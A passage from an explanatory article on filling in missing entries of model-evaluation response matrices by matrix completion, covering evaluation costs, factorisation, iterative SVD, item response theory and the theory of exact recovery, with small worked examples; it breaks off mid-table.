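# Filling in missing model responses by matrix completion to cut the cost of evaluating many models

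## The table of model responses and the cost of filling it

Matrix completion estimates the missing entries of a table from the entries that are present. People who evaluate machine-learning models are interested in it because they often need to compare many models on many test inputs, which takes one run for each pair of model and input. With matrix completion, they can run each model on a fraction of the inputs and predict the remaining responses from the pattern that the models share. In this field, a probe is a fixed test input used to compare models' responses. In collaborative probing, each model gets its own random subset of the probes, and a single calculation over all the models fills the gaps.

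Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest public model repository, counted more than 2 million models in 2025. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested a little over 2,000 models on 2,500 questions each, about five million runs in total, and they estimate that testing millions of models could take billions of runs. Such testing can uncover better models. In one family, they found rarely downloaded variants that raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 83.2% to 96.0%. Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, point out that the scores in a release announcement are a small part of the evaluations behind it, since developers rerun the same tests on successive versions of a model.

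### The response matrix

A response matrix has one row per model and one column per test input, and each entry records the response or its score. The small example below uses invented grades out of ten.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Model B | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Model C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Model D | 4 | ? | ? | 5 | ? |

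Models A, B and C are anchor models, which have already been run on most or all of the inputs. Their responses help predict those of other models. Model D is a target model, with only a few measured responses. The mask is a second table of the same shape, with a 1 for every measured entry and a 0 for every gap, so D's row in the mask is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. D's observed fraction, *p*, is the share of inputs it was run on, here 2/5 = 0.4.

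Grades are only one kind of entry. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) uses graded translations, but also multiple-choice questions, where the entry is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An entry may also be a raw output. A classifier that sorts pictures into fifty kinds of animal produces fifty numbers, called logits, for every picture. Each logit corresponds to one kind, and a higher logit means the picture counts more strongly as that kind. *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (Kahana, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) gave each logit its own row, so 1,500 classifiers made a table of more than 85,000 rows. A single run of a classifier fills one entry in each of its rows, and a skipped run leaves a gap in each, so the cost depends on the number of models rather than the number of rows.

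In a coarse table, each column can represent a whole benchmark (a published set of test questions), and each entry is a model's score on that benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled such a table from public sources, with 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 23.3% of the entries present.

### What a full table costs

For model *i*, let *L* be the cost of loading it into memory, *k* the number of inputs on which it runs, *r* the cost of producing one response and *g* the cost of grading one. Imputation, the replacement of missing entries by predicted values, adds a single cost *F* for fitting the predictor. For *M* models the total is

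$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl[\, L_i + k_i\,(r_i + g_i) \,\bigr] + F .$$

If the same fraction *p* of *N* inputs is observed for every model, each model is run on *k* = *pN* inputs. Filling the whole table for the 1,500 classifiers and 8,000 images of Kahana and colleagues would take 12 million runs. At *p* = 4%, each classifier is run on 320 images, for a total of 480,000 runs, 25 times fewer. In their search task, observing 4% of the responses and imputing the rest worked about as well as observing 15% without imputation, which does not show that 320 images are as good as all 8,000.

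Imputation saves a smaller share of the time and money than of the runs, because every model still has to be loaded into memory once, whether it then processes 320 inputs or 8,000. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *InstantInfer*, measured start-up times for language models of around 50 seconds below 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds at about 70 billion and 300 seconds above 400 billion. Once the model was ready, the first piece of a reply took between 0.08 and 0.81 seconds. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, report a shorter start-up of 20 seconds for a model of 3 billion parameters and find that the time to load the weights grows in proportion to their size, but they loaded the weights from files already cached in the computer's memory. Someone who evaluates a repository of models loads each one for the first time. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports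 that such a first start takes more than three minutes for a model of 8 billion parameters, roughly 18 times as long as a warm restart of 11 seconds, and that most of this time is spent reading the weights from storage.

Suppose that a model takes 50 seconds to load and a tenth of a second per short response. Running all 8,000 inputs then takes 850 seconds. Running 320 inputs, 25 times fewer, takes 82 seconds, or about a tenth of the time. Running only 80 inputs takes 58 seconds, which is less than 15 times faster than the full set. The speedup can't exceed 17 times, however few inputs are run, because loading alone takes 50 seconds. Running many inputs at once reduces the time per response and lowers this limit further.

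The balance is different when responses are long or the model sits behind a company's paid interface, in which case the company does the loading. The other costs are then small compared with *r*, so skipping an input saves nearly its full price. An agent that repairs software, for example, may take dozens of steps per task. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites several hundred dollars for one pass of a frontier model over SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, and more than 2,200 dollars for the most expensive model on a version of the test that includes images. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking has been rising even as inference gets cheaper, and attributes this to larger models and longer chains of reasoning.

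The cost per response also varies widely between models. *EarthVerse* (2026) ran ten models on the same benchmark of Earth-science tasks, at a cost per model that ranged from about $43 to $3,272. The three most expensive models account for 63% of the total. With costs like these, it makes sense to run the cheap models on every task and leave the gaps in the rows of the expensive ones. The formula allows this because *k* can differ from model to model.

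Grading usually costs less than generating responses, but it can matter. In the forecasting benchmark *FutureSim* (2026), a run cost about 50 dollars for one model and 150 for another at metered prices, while matching the answers of a full run, which took more than 10,000 queries, cost under 50. Skipping an input saves the cost of both the response and its grading. Fisch and colleagues stress this difference from methods that replace human graders with cheaper automatic ones but still have to pay for every response. They also found that *F* was small for tables of the size they used. The formula doesn't specify who paid for the anchor models' responses. Their rows belong in the sum like any others unless the responses already exist, in which case they add no cost.

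### Viewers, films and low rank

The method for predicting missing responses comes from film recommendation. A service such as Netflix has a table of viewers and films in which almost every entry is missing, because each viewer has rated at most a small share of the catalogue. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes how to predict the missing ratings by giving each viewer and each film a short list of numbers. In its two-number illustration, one number places a film on a scale from serious to escapist, and the other on a scale from aimed at women to aimed at men. A viewer's two numbers show which end of each scale they prefer. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the predicted rating, relative to the film's average. The numbers are calculated from the ratings alone, so nobody has to decide what they mean,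 and some have no obvious interpretation. In model evaluation, the models take the place of the viewers and the inputs take the place of the films.

In the small table above, the rows for models A, B and C are weighted sums of two patterns across the five inputs, (2, 0, 1, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 1, 1, 2). A's row is four times the first pattern plus the second, B's is the first plus four times the second, and C's is three times the first plus three times the second. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of patterns whose weighted sums can produce every row, so these rows have rank 2. A low-rank matrix needs only a few patterns to produce a great many rows. Factorisation means writing the matrix as a product of short vectors, one for each model and one for each input. Model A's vector is (4, 1) and input 4's is (2, 1), so the entry where they meet is 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9.

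Model D scored 4 on input 1, whose vector is (2, 0), so the first number in D's vector must be 2. It scored 5 on input 4, and 2 × 2 plus the second number makes 5, so the second number is 1. With the vector (2, 1), the missing grades come out as 2, 3 and 4, and D's average over all five inputs is 3.6. The sample mean, the plain average of the two measured grades, is 4.5, which is too high because the two measured inputs happen to be among those on which D does best.

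The method does well in this example because the grades fit the two patterns exactly. Suppose instead that D had made a mistake on input 4 and scored 4, with everything else unchanged. Its second number becomes 0, the predicted grades fall to 0, 2 and 2, and the imputed average is 2.4 against a true value of 3.4. The sample mean of 4.0 is now closer. Two measurements are the minimum needed to find two numbers, so there are no extra measurements to offset an unusual score.

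Large tables leave more measurements to spare. A rank of *r* requires *r* numbers for every row and every column. A table with 85,000 rows, 8,000 columns and a rank of, say, 100 therefore has 9.3 million numbers to find. The full table has 680 million entries, so measuring 4% of them gives 27 million. By a simple count that is enough, although the measurements may not fall in the right places. In collaborative probing, no row has to be complete, so the vectors of both the inputs and the models are unknown at the start, and the fitting has to find them together.

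The number of patterns needed to describe a real table depends on whether its columns are whole benchmarks or single prompts. Zeng and Papailiopoulos find that two numbers per model largely determine its benchmark scores, with two patterns accounting for more than 90% of the variation in the largest blocks of their table without gaps. For single prompts, Fisch and colleagues report that up to 16 patterns are needed to account for just over half of the variation. This difference is roughly what one would expect, because a benchmark score averages over many questions, so the quirks of individual questions largely cancel.

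The analogy with films is imperfect because viewers mostly choose films they expect to like, whereas an evaluator can draw the inputs at random and so knows why each response is missing. But a response matrix contains no information about a model that has never run, just as a ratings table contains none about a viewer who has rated no films.

### Which inputs to run

Suppose the budget allows 320 of the 8,000 inputs per model. The simplest plan is to draw 320 inputs once and use them for every model. Kahana and colleagues observe, in their search for overlooked models, that the ranking becomes noisy if one model draws easy questions and another draws hard ones. Using the same questions for every model cancels much of the effect of difficulty. But the other 7,680 columns stay empty, and imputation needs some responses in a column to predict the rest, so it can fill these columns only if anchor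 models have already answered those inputs.

A different random subset for each model spreads the same 480,000 runs over the whole table, so about 60 of the 1,500 models run on each input. Every column then has some responses to learn from, which collaborative probing relies on. However, two models share few inputs (13 on average, at 4%), which makes a direct comparison of their sample means less precise. Fisch and colleagues tried both plans on target models, with anchor models in the table. The choice of plan made practically no difference when estimating a single model's average, but shared inputs were clearly better for estimating the difference between two target models, with or without imputation.

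The remaining option is to choose a small subset of inputs that represents the rest. Anchor Points, an earlier method whose anchors are inputs rather than models, chooses them by how the scores of past models correlate. Most such methods first need question-by-question results from many models, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos note in their survey, so they suit established benchmarks better than new ones. In tests by Fisch and colleagues, Anchor Points sometimes did quite well with a fairly large subset, but its accuracy varied considerably between datasets. Choosing inputs can also be combined with imputing the responses to the rest. Kahana and colleagues drew their images at random but think a smaller, curated set would probably work.

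### Four uses of a filled table

How accurate the imputed values must be depends on their use. Predicting whether a particular model got a particular question right is the most demanding use, because errors can't average out over many responses. For these right-or-wrong entries, the prediction is typically a number such as 0.7, which is at best a probability. Whole benchmark scores are easier to predict, but even there the predictions of Zeng and Papailiopoulos have a median error of 4.6 points.

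A second use treats the whole row as a description, so that a search can find models that behave alike. Individual errors matter less here, as long as the right row is still the nearest. But in the image-classifier search, errors on a few probes matter far more than errors elsewhere, because the search compares only the probes on which the query's logit was highest. Comparing only these probes gave much better matches than comparing the full set.

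Imputation errors in opposite directions cancel in a model's average score, but a consistent bias remains. If 4% of responses are observed, the other 96% of the average comes from imputed values, so a predictor that is on average five points too high on them raises the estimate by 4.8 points. Imputing more entries does not reduce this error. Fisch and colleagues compare predictions with measured responses and correct the average by the difference.

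Finding the best model, or ranking them all, depends only on differences between scores, so an error common to every model is harmless. When only the best model matters, a large error on a model far from the top is harmless too. Allowing a margin of five points on the true scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their completed table kept 92.1% of pairwise rankings. Picking the best model is less reliable than that figure suggests, because among hundreds of close candidates, the one with the highest imputed average will tend to be one whose score was overestimated. It can also be done without imputing any responses. Kahana and colleagues drop weak models after a few dozen questions and use the rest of the budget on the remaining models. With an average of 50 questions per model, the one they pick ranks, on average, between first and fourth in each family.

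## How the missing responses are computed

The calculation for model D used known input vectors and grades that fitted two patterns exactly. In real tables, the input vectors are unknown and the grades don't fit exactly, so the standard approach is to search for the vectors whose products come closest to the measured entries.

Let $x_{ij}$ be the response of model *i* to input *j*, $u_i$ the model's vector and $v_j$ the input's vector. Each vector has *r* numbers, where *r* is the rank. The model vectors form the rows of a matrix *U*, the input vectors form the rows of a matrix *V*, and the completed table is the product $UV^\top$. Fitting means choosing *U* and *V* to minimise

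$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}\bigl(x_{ij}-u_i\cdot v_j\bigr)^2\;+\;\lambda\Bigl(\sum_i\lVert u_i\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert v_j\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

Ω is the set of entries with a 1 in the mask, so the first sum covers only measured entries. If the gaps counted as zeros and only 4% of entries were observed, the other 96% would pull the predictions towards zero. The second part penalises large numbers in the vectors, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Koren and colleagues prefer this objective to an older practice in film recommendation of filling the gaps with estimates before factorising. That practice made the data much larger, and inaccurate estimates could distort the result.

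### Alternating least squares

No formula gives the best *U* and *V* together, because the objective multiplies one unknown by the other. With *V* held fixed, however, finding each model's vector is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the same is true of the input vectors when *U* is fixed. Alternating least squares (ALS) takes advantage of this:

1. Start with random numbers in *V*.
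2. Keep *V* fixed and compute every model's vector from that model's measured responses.
3. Keep *U* fixed and compute every input's vector from the measured responses in its column.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops falling.

In step 2, the vector for model *i* is

$$u_i=\Bigl(\sum_{j\in\Omega_i}v_jv_j^\top+\lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_{j\in\Omega_i}x_{ij}\,v_j ,$$

where $\Omega_i$ is the set of inputs on which the model ran and *I* is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this calculation ridge regression. Step 3 uses the same formula with the roles of models and inputs exchanged. At rank 1 each vector is a single number, and the formula becomes a simple fraction:

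$$u_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in\Omega_i} v_j\,x_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in\Omega_i} v_j^2+\lambda}.$$

For example, inputs 1 to 4 have the numbers 2, 1, 3 and 4, and a model scored 6 on input 1 and 12 on input 4. Without a penalty, the model's number is (2 × 6 + 4 × 12) / (2² + 4²) = 60/20 = 3. Each predicted response is the model's number times the input's number, which gives 3 on input 2 and 9 on input 3. With a penalty of λ = 1, the model's number is 60/21, or about 2.86, and the prediction for input 3 falls to about 8.57.

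The next step updates the inputs' numbers. Suppose two other models, whose numbers are 1 and 2, scored 4 and 5 on input 3. Without a penalty, the input's number changes from 3 to (1 × 4 + 2 × 5) / (1² + 2²) = 2.8, and the first model's predicted response drops from 9 to 8.4. The next pass recomputes the models' numbers from the new input numbers, and so on.

No step can raise the objective, so its value converges, but the value it reaches can depend on the random start. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore average the results of several starts. Each model's update is independent of the others, so the updates can run in parallel. A model added after fitting needs only one row update, using the existing input vectors. Koren and colleagues also describe an alternative, stochastic gradient descent, which goes through the measured entries one at a time and slightly adjusts the two vectors involved.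 They find it generally easier and faster than ALS, except when the work can run in parallel or the table has few gaps.

### Shrinkage and offsets

The penalty lowered the model's number from 3 to 2.86 and its predictions on the two measured inputs to 5.71 and 11.43. These predictions fit the measured responses less well, but a lucky or unlucky response now has less influence on the predictions for other inputs. This protection matters most when there are few measurements. If the model had run on 200 inputs with the same mix of numbers, the fraction would be 6,000/2,001, and the penalty would lower the result by only 0.05%, compared with 4.8% for two inputs. Koren and colleagues apply the penalty once per measured entry rather than once per vector. The two-input model's number is then 60/22, and the shrinkage does not decrease as measurements are added.

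Shrinking towards zero makes little sense for a table of percentages, where it amounts to assuming that a model with few measurements gets nearly everything wrong. The usual remedy is to describe the general level of the scores separately, with offsets:

$$\hat{x}_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+u_i\cdot v_j .$$

Here μ is the average over the whole table, the offset $a_i$ is how far model *i* tends to be above or below that average, and $b_j$ is the same for input *j*. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than average, and a critical viewer tends to give 0.3 less, so the estimate for this viewer's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9 stars. The vectors then only have to describe how the viewer's rating differs from that estimate. When the penalty shrinks the vectors to zero, the prediction is the average plus the two offsets.

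Estimating the offsets from plain averages can go wrong if models ran on different inputs. Suppose the table's average is 60 and a model ran only on two easy inputs, on which models average 80. It scored 80 on both, so it is an average model, but its row mean is 20 points above the table's average. For a third input of the same kind, the prediction from plain averages is 60 + 20 + 20 = 100, with one 20 for the model and one for the input, which counts the easiness twice. Koren and colleagues avoid this by fitting the offsets and the vectors together. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use plain averages, but they first rescale each column to have a mean of zero, which removes the differences in difficulty before they compute the row means.

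Offsets also affect what a stated rank means. The model and input offsets can each add one to the rank, so a factorisation of rank 2 with offsets can describe a table of rank 4.

### Filling, truncating and refilling

Another group of methods uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into patterns and orders them by strength, measured by a number called the singular value. Truncation keeps only the first *r* patterns, and no other matrix of rank *r* is closer to the original in squared error than the result. But an ordinary SVD needs a number in every cell, so it can't run on a table with gaps.

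Iterative SVD starts by filling each gap with a provisional number. Fisch and colleagues use the mean of the model's measured responses. They then compute the truncated SVD of the filled table, replace only the values in the gaps with those from the SVD, and repeat. Suppose one model scores 2 and 4 on two inputs, while another scores 3 on the first and has a gap on the second. At rank 1 the rows have to be proportional, so the missing value should be 6. The gap starts at 3, the second model's only measured score. The first round raises it to about 3.4, the second to 3.7 and the third to 4.0, and further rounds bring it closer to 6. Stopping early leaves the value between the row mean and the fitted pattern, which has much the same effect as a penalty.

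By default, Fisch and colleagues run eight rounds, one each at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8, then four at rank 16. They did not tune this schedule extensively. Starting with a low rank makes sense because a high-rank approximation of the first filled table would reproduce the row means almost unchanged. The schedule is based on HardImpute, which also raises the rank step by step but continues until the values settle. Iterative SVD seeks the same minimum as a factorisation without a penalty, but in its simple form it processes the whole table in every round. When 4% of the entries are observed, that is 25 times as many entries as ALS processes.

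*Spectral Regularization Algorithms for Learning Large Incomplete Matrices* (Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) introduced a variant called Soft-Impute. It follows the same loop but subtracts a constant from every singular value and drops the patterns whose values fall to zero or below, instead of keeping a fixed number of patterns. If the singular values are 10, 4 and 1, truncation at rank 2 keeps 10 and 4, while Soft-Impute with a constant of 2 keeps 8 and 2. The constant serves as the penalty λ and determines the rank.

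Soft-Impute finds the completed table *Z* that minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}(x_{ij}-z_{ij})^2+\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_* ,$$

where $\lVert Z\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Ideally one would penalise the rank itself, but the rank jumps from one whole number to the next, which makes it very hard to minimise. The nuclear norm is its tightest convex substitute, as Saul, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Subzero matrix completion for sparse data analysis*, note. Convex means that the problem has no false minima in which a search could get stuck, so the starting values don't affect how good a solution the search can reach. Mazumder and colleagues solve it for a whole series of penalties, starting each search from the previous solution, which makes it cheap to compare many values of λ.

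Hastie, Mazumder and colleagues (2015) point out that nuclear-norm minimisation and penalised factorisation solve equivalent problems in some cases. This is because the nuclear norm of a matrix equals the smallest value of half the penalty term, $\tfrac12(\sum_i\lVert u_i\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert v_j\rVert^2)$, over all the ways of writing the matrix as a product. For a table with the single entry 12, the factors 3 and 4 give ½(9 + 16) = 12.5, while two equal factors of √12 give the minimum of 12, which is also the table's only singular value. If the factorisation allows enough patterns, both methods therefore have the same best solution for the same λ. *softImpute Vignette* (Hastie, 2014) describes a software package that offers both methods, and Hastie believes the alternating regressions are faster.

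Papers use the names of these methods inconsistently, so the stated objective is a better guide than the name. Kahana and colleagues write that they complete their table of image classifiers with "truncated SVD", but their objective uses the mask to count only the measured entries, and they minimise it by alternating between *U* and *V*. This is a factorisation like the one at the start of this section, but without the penalty. The usage comes from film recommendation, where Koren and Bell give "SVD" as another name for matrix factorisation. Conversely, Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe a version of Soft-Impute that truncates at a fixed rank and has no penalty to tune, which makes it closer to iterative SVD.

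### Bounded scores and right-or-wrong answers

A weighted sum of patterns can be any number, so a factorisation may predict a score of 104%. Differences near the ends of the scale also tend to mean more than differences in the middle. Going from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths of the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth. The logit transform, log(*s* / (100 − *s*)) for a percentage score *s*, deals with both problems. It converts 50% to 0, 90% to 2.2 and 99% to 4.6, and its values have no upper or lower limit. The step from 50% to 55% becomes 0.2, and the step from 94% to 99% becomes 1.8.

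Zeng and Papailiopoulos apply the logit transform to benchmark scores, after moving scores of exactly 0 or 100 slightly inwards because their logits would be infinite. They then rescale each column to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, fit the factorisation, and undo the rescaling and the transform. They skip the logit step for ratings with no natural maximum, such as those from head-to-head contests between chatbots.

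Converting predictions from logits back to scores can bias their average. Suppose the true logit is equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below a prediction of 2.2. The prediction converts to a score of 90%, but the two possible true scores are about 77% and 96%, which average 86%. Predictions that are right on average on the logit scale can therefore give scores that are too high on average for strong models and too low for weak ones.

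The transform is no help when each entry is simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong, since every entry is then at one end of the scale. A more suitable approach is to model the probability of a right answer. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does this. In its two-parameter form,

$$P(x_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}} .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of model *i*, $b_j$ is the difficulty of input *j*, and $a_j$ is the input's discrimination, which determines how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. (These $a_j$ and $b_j$ are unrelated to the offsets above.) A model whose ability equals an input's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

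The log-odds of a right answer are $a_j\theta_i-a_jb_j$. This is the dot product of a model vector $(\theta_i, 1)$ and an input vector $(a_j, -a_jb_j)$, so the theory is a factorisation of the log-odds table with rank at most 2 and the second entry of every model vector fixed at 1. Fitting it means finding the parameters that make the recorded answers most probable, rather than those that minimise squared error. The fit needs a penalty or something equivalent, because otherwise a model that has answered every question correctly would get an infinite ability.

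When inputs differ in discrimination, which of two is harder can depend on the model's ability. If both have difficulty 1 and their discriminations are 2 and 0.5, a model of ability 0 has a 12% chance of answering the first correctly and a 38% chance on the second. For a model of ability 2, the chances are 88% and 62%. But as long as all the discriminations are positive, the more able of two models has the better chance on every input. This form of the theory therefore can't describe one model that is better at mathematics and another that is better at translation, as with models A and B in the small table of grades. Giving each model several abilities removes this limit and turns the theory into a general factorisation on the log-odds scale.

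Fisch and colleagues regard matrix completion as a generalisation of item response theory because it can capture interactions between models and inputs that a single ability score per model misses. In their tests on right-or-wrong data, the two-parameter form of item response theory helped less than iterative SVD. Strictly, the generalisation holds on the log-odds scale, whereas their iterative SVD works directly on the zeros and ones. On the zero-one scale, a single ability score can produce S-shaped curves that take more than two patterns to approximate. This is one reason the rank of a table depends on how its entries are expressed.

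### Neighbours and neural networks

A simpler approach is to find models that behave like the target and average their responses. *N²-Bench* (Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2025) divides this method into two steps. The first computes the distance between two models' rows, usually as the mean squared difference over the inputs on which both models ran. The second takes all the rows close enough to the target's and averages their responses to the missing input. The same steps work on columns, which represent inputs, and some variants combine rows and columns.

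In the small table, model D scored 4 and 5 on inputs 1 and 4. Its distance is 16 from model A, 2.5 from B and 10 from C, so B is the nearest neighbour. Copying B's responses fills D's three gaps with 8, 5 and 9, whereas using the two patterns gave 2, 3 and 4. The nearest-neighbour method does badly here because no other model mixes the patterns in the same proportions as D, and averaging existing rows can't produce a new mixture. A close match is more likely when the table contains many models, and the method doesn't require the table to have a low rank. But computing the distances requires enough inputs that both models have run on, and these are scarce when each model runs on its own small random subset.

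Chin and colleagues tested the method on 15 openly available language models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Each entry was the distribution of a model's results on one subject over 100 wordings of the prompt. They kept each entry with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70% and used neighbours to predict the missing distributions. The error, measured as the largest gap between the predicted and true cumulative distributions, fell as more entries were available. The test compared only nearest-neighbour variants, so it doesn't show whether neighbours or factorisation work better for language models. It does show that the method can predict a whole distribution, given only a suitable way to measure the distance between distributions and a suitable way to average them.

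Neural networks can replace the weighted sums with more flexible functions. Fisch and colleagues tried a small network that predicts a target model's score on a prompt from the anchor models' scores on it. Like the earlier methods, it has to learn from the table being filled. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, instead pretrained MatrixFormer, a network of about 78 million parameters, on more than a million artificial tables. These included low-rank tables and tables with many weak patterns, and their gaps were arranged in various ways. MatrixFormer fills every gap in a new table in a single pass, without further training. It predicts a probability distribution for each gap and uses the mean as the imputed value.

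They tested the method on four tables of language-model and embedding-model scores. In each round, they set aside about a tenth of the models, revealed their scores on up to 15 selected tasks and predicted their remaining scores. The comparison method, kernel ridge, predicts the missing scores from the revealed ones using the correlations between tasks. The table shows the errors with 15 tasks selected. An error of 1 equals the standard deviation of a task's scores across models.

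| Score table | Models | Tasks | Entries present | MatrixFormer error | Kernel ridge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 118 | 114 | 31.1% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| BenchPress | 83 | 49 | 33.8% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| MTEB | 263 | 56 | 77.3% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU | 5,452 | 57 | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |

The pretrained network did better than kernel ridge on the two sparse tables, Merged and BenchPress, and about as well on MTEB. It did worse on the complete MMLU table, where kernel ridge had thousands of models to estimate the correlations from. Much of the network's lead on Merged comes from one of the ten rounds, in which kernel ridge made a very large error after receiving an extreme score. Without that round, the errors are 0.602 for the network and 0.637 for kernel ridge. On BenchPress, an early version of the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled, even the lower error is close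 to one standard deviation. The columns in all four tables are whole tasks or subjects, and the comparison does not include ALS, so the network may not keep its advantage on single prompts or against a well-tuned factorisation.

### Choosing the rank and the penalty

Raising the rank never worsens the best possible fit to the measured entries, so the error on those entries can't be used to choose the rank. The usual solution is to hide some known entries, fit the rest at several ranks and penalties, and keep the setting that best predicts the hidden values. The error at that setting is slightly too low an estimate of the error on new entries, because it is the lowest of several. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore use one set of hidden scores to choose the penalty and another to report the error.

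The four-input example shows how too high a rank can make predictions worse. Suppose the model scored 13 on input 4 instead of 12 by luck, and its true response to input 3 is 9. At rank 1 its number becomes 64/20 = 3.2, and the prediction for input 3 is 9.6. Now suppose we add a second pattern, giving inputs 1, 3 and 4 the vectors (2, 1), (3, −2) and (4, 1). As with model D, two measurements must now determine two numbers, and the model's vector becomes (3.5, −1). This fits both measured responses exactly, but the prediction for input 3 is 3 × 3.5 + 2 = 12.5. A one-point error in a measured response has led to a 3.5-point error in the imputed one. A penalty of 1 brings the prediction down to 7.6, which is much closer to 9. With a suitable penalty, setting the rank somewhat too high does less harm.

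The risk of overfitting depends on how many scores there are for each number being fitted. The benchmark table of Zeng and Papailiopoulos contains 2,604 scores. Rank 2 requires fitting 434 numbers, two for each model and two for each benchmark, while rank 10 requires 2,170, almost as many as there are scores. Some benchmarks have only eight scores, too few to determine ten numbers without a regularization penalty. Unsurprisingly, the error on hidden scores was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks, with or without the logit transform.

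Fisch and colleagues found that higher ranks continued to help. They measured the benefit as the reduction in the width of the confidence interval, the range of plausible values for a model's true average. With half of the target models' responses observed, the average reduction over five datasets was 7.6% at rank 1, 9.2% at rank 2, 12.5% at rank 16 and 13.0% at rank 32. The two results are compatible because single prompts have more patterns to find than whole benchmarks do, and there was much more data per model. Half of MMLU, for instance, provides about 7,000 responses for each target model, compared with an average of 31 scores per model in the benchmark table. The gain was smallest on SWE-bench, the set of software issues, which had only 12 systems. A table with 12 rows can't have a rank above 12, so truncating it at rank 16 or 32 changes nothing.

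The hidden entries should resemble the real gaps. If the aim is to predict new models from a handful of scores each, hiding a few random entries from well-measured models makes the task too easy and can favour too high a rank. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed a group of newer models from the data used to learn the patterns, and rank 2 was still best on the logit scale. They kept only one row per model and one column per family of benchmarks, because near-copies also make the task too easy. For example, a hidden score can be predicted almost directly from the score of another version of the same model.

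## What theory requires for the imputed values to be right

A low error on hidden entries shows that a method can predict entries like those, but not when it will fail on others. Matrix completion theory studies the more general conditions under which the measured entries of a table determine the rest. *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) lists three assumptions that most results share: the table has low rank, its patterns are spread over many rows and columns, and there are enough measurements. Most results also assume that the measured entries are selected at random, so which entries are missing does not depend on their values.

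### Low rank and enough measurements

A table with *M* rows, *N* columns and rank *r* has

$$r\,(M+N-r)$$

free numbers. This is slightly fewer than *r* for every row and every column, because different factors can give the same table. At rank 1, for example, doubling every model's number and halving every input's number changes no prediction. At rank *r*, this freedom makes *r*² of the numbers redundant. For the table of image classifiers, with 85,000 rows and 8,000 columns, a rank of 50 leaves 50 × (93,000 − 50), or about 4.6 million free numbers. That is 0.7% of the table's 680 million entries. Measuring 4% of the entries gives almost six measurements per free number.

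In general, no method can recover a table from fewer measurements than the table has free parameters. *On the Power of Adaptivity in Matrix Completion and Approximation* (2014) notes that a limit of this order holds even when each measurement can depend on the results of earlier ones.

Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, proved that a number of measurements not far above this limit can be enough. They considered a randomly generated table with *n* rows, *n* columns and rank *r*, of which we see *m* entries chosen uniformly at random. Suppose that

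$$m \ge C\,n^{1.2}\,r\,\log n ,$$

where *C* is a constant whose value they do not give. Then, with very high probability, only one table has the smallest nuclear norm among all those that match the measurements, and it is the true table, with no error in any entry. The result holds for ranks up to $n^{1/5}$, which is only 6 for a table with 8,000 rows and columns. For higher ranks the exponent rises to 1.25. Since the whole table has *n*² entries, making it ten times as tall and ten times as wide cuts the required fraction roughly sixfold, if we ignore the logarithm.

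Exact recovery requires an exactly low-rank table and error-free measurements, conditions that no real response matrix meets. *Matrix Completion Survey* (2025) points out that nuclear-norm minimisation is also stable to noise, so small errors in the measurements cause only a limited error in the completed table.

### Overlap between models

Having enough measurements in total doesn't help if some rows or columns have too few. A model's vector has *r* numbers, so the model has to run on at least *r* inputs, and each input needs responses in at least *r* rows. *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (Recht, 2009) shows that if single entries are drawn at random from the whole table, it takes at least about *n* log *n* draws to get one in every row and column, where *n* is the longer side. For 85,000 rows that is nearly a million. Collaborative probing avoids empty rows by giving every model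 the same number of inputs.

The missing values can be undetermined even when every row and column of the table has at least one observed value. In the invented example below, models A and B ran on inputs 1 and 2, and models C and D on inputs 3 and 4.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | ? | ? |
| Model B | 3 | 6 | ? | ? |
| Model C | ? | ? | 1 | 3 |
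| Model D | ? | ? | 2 | 6 |

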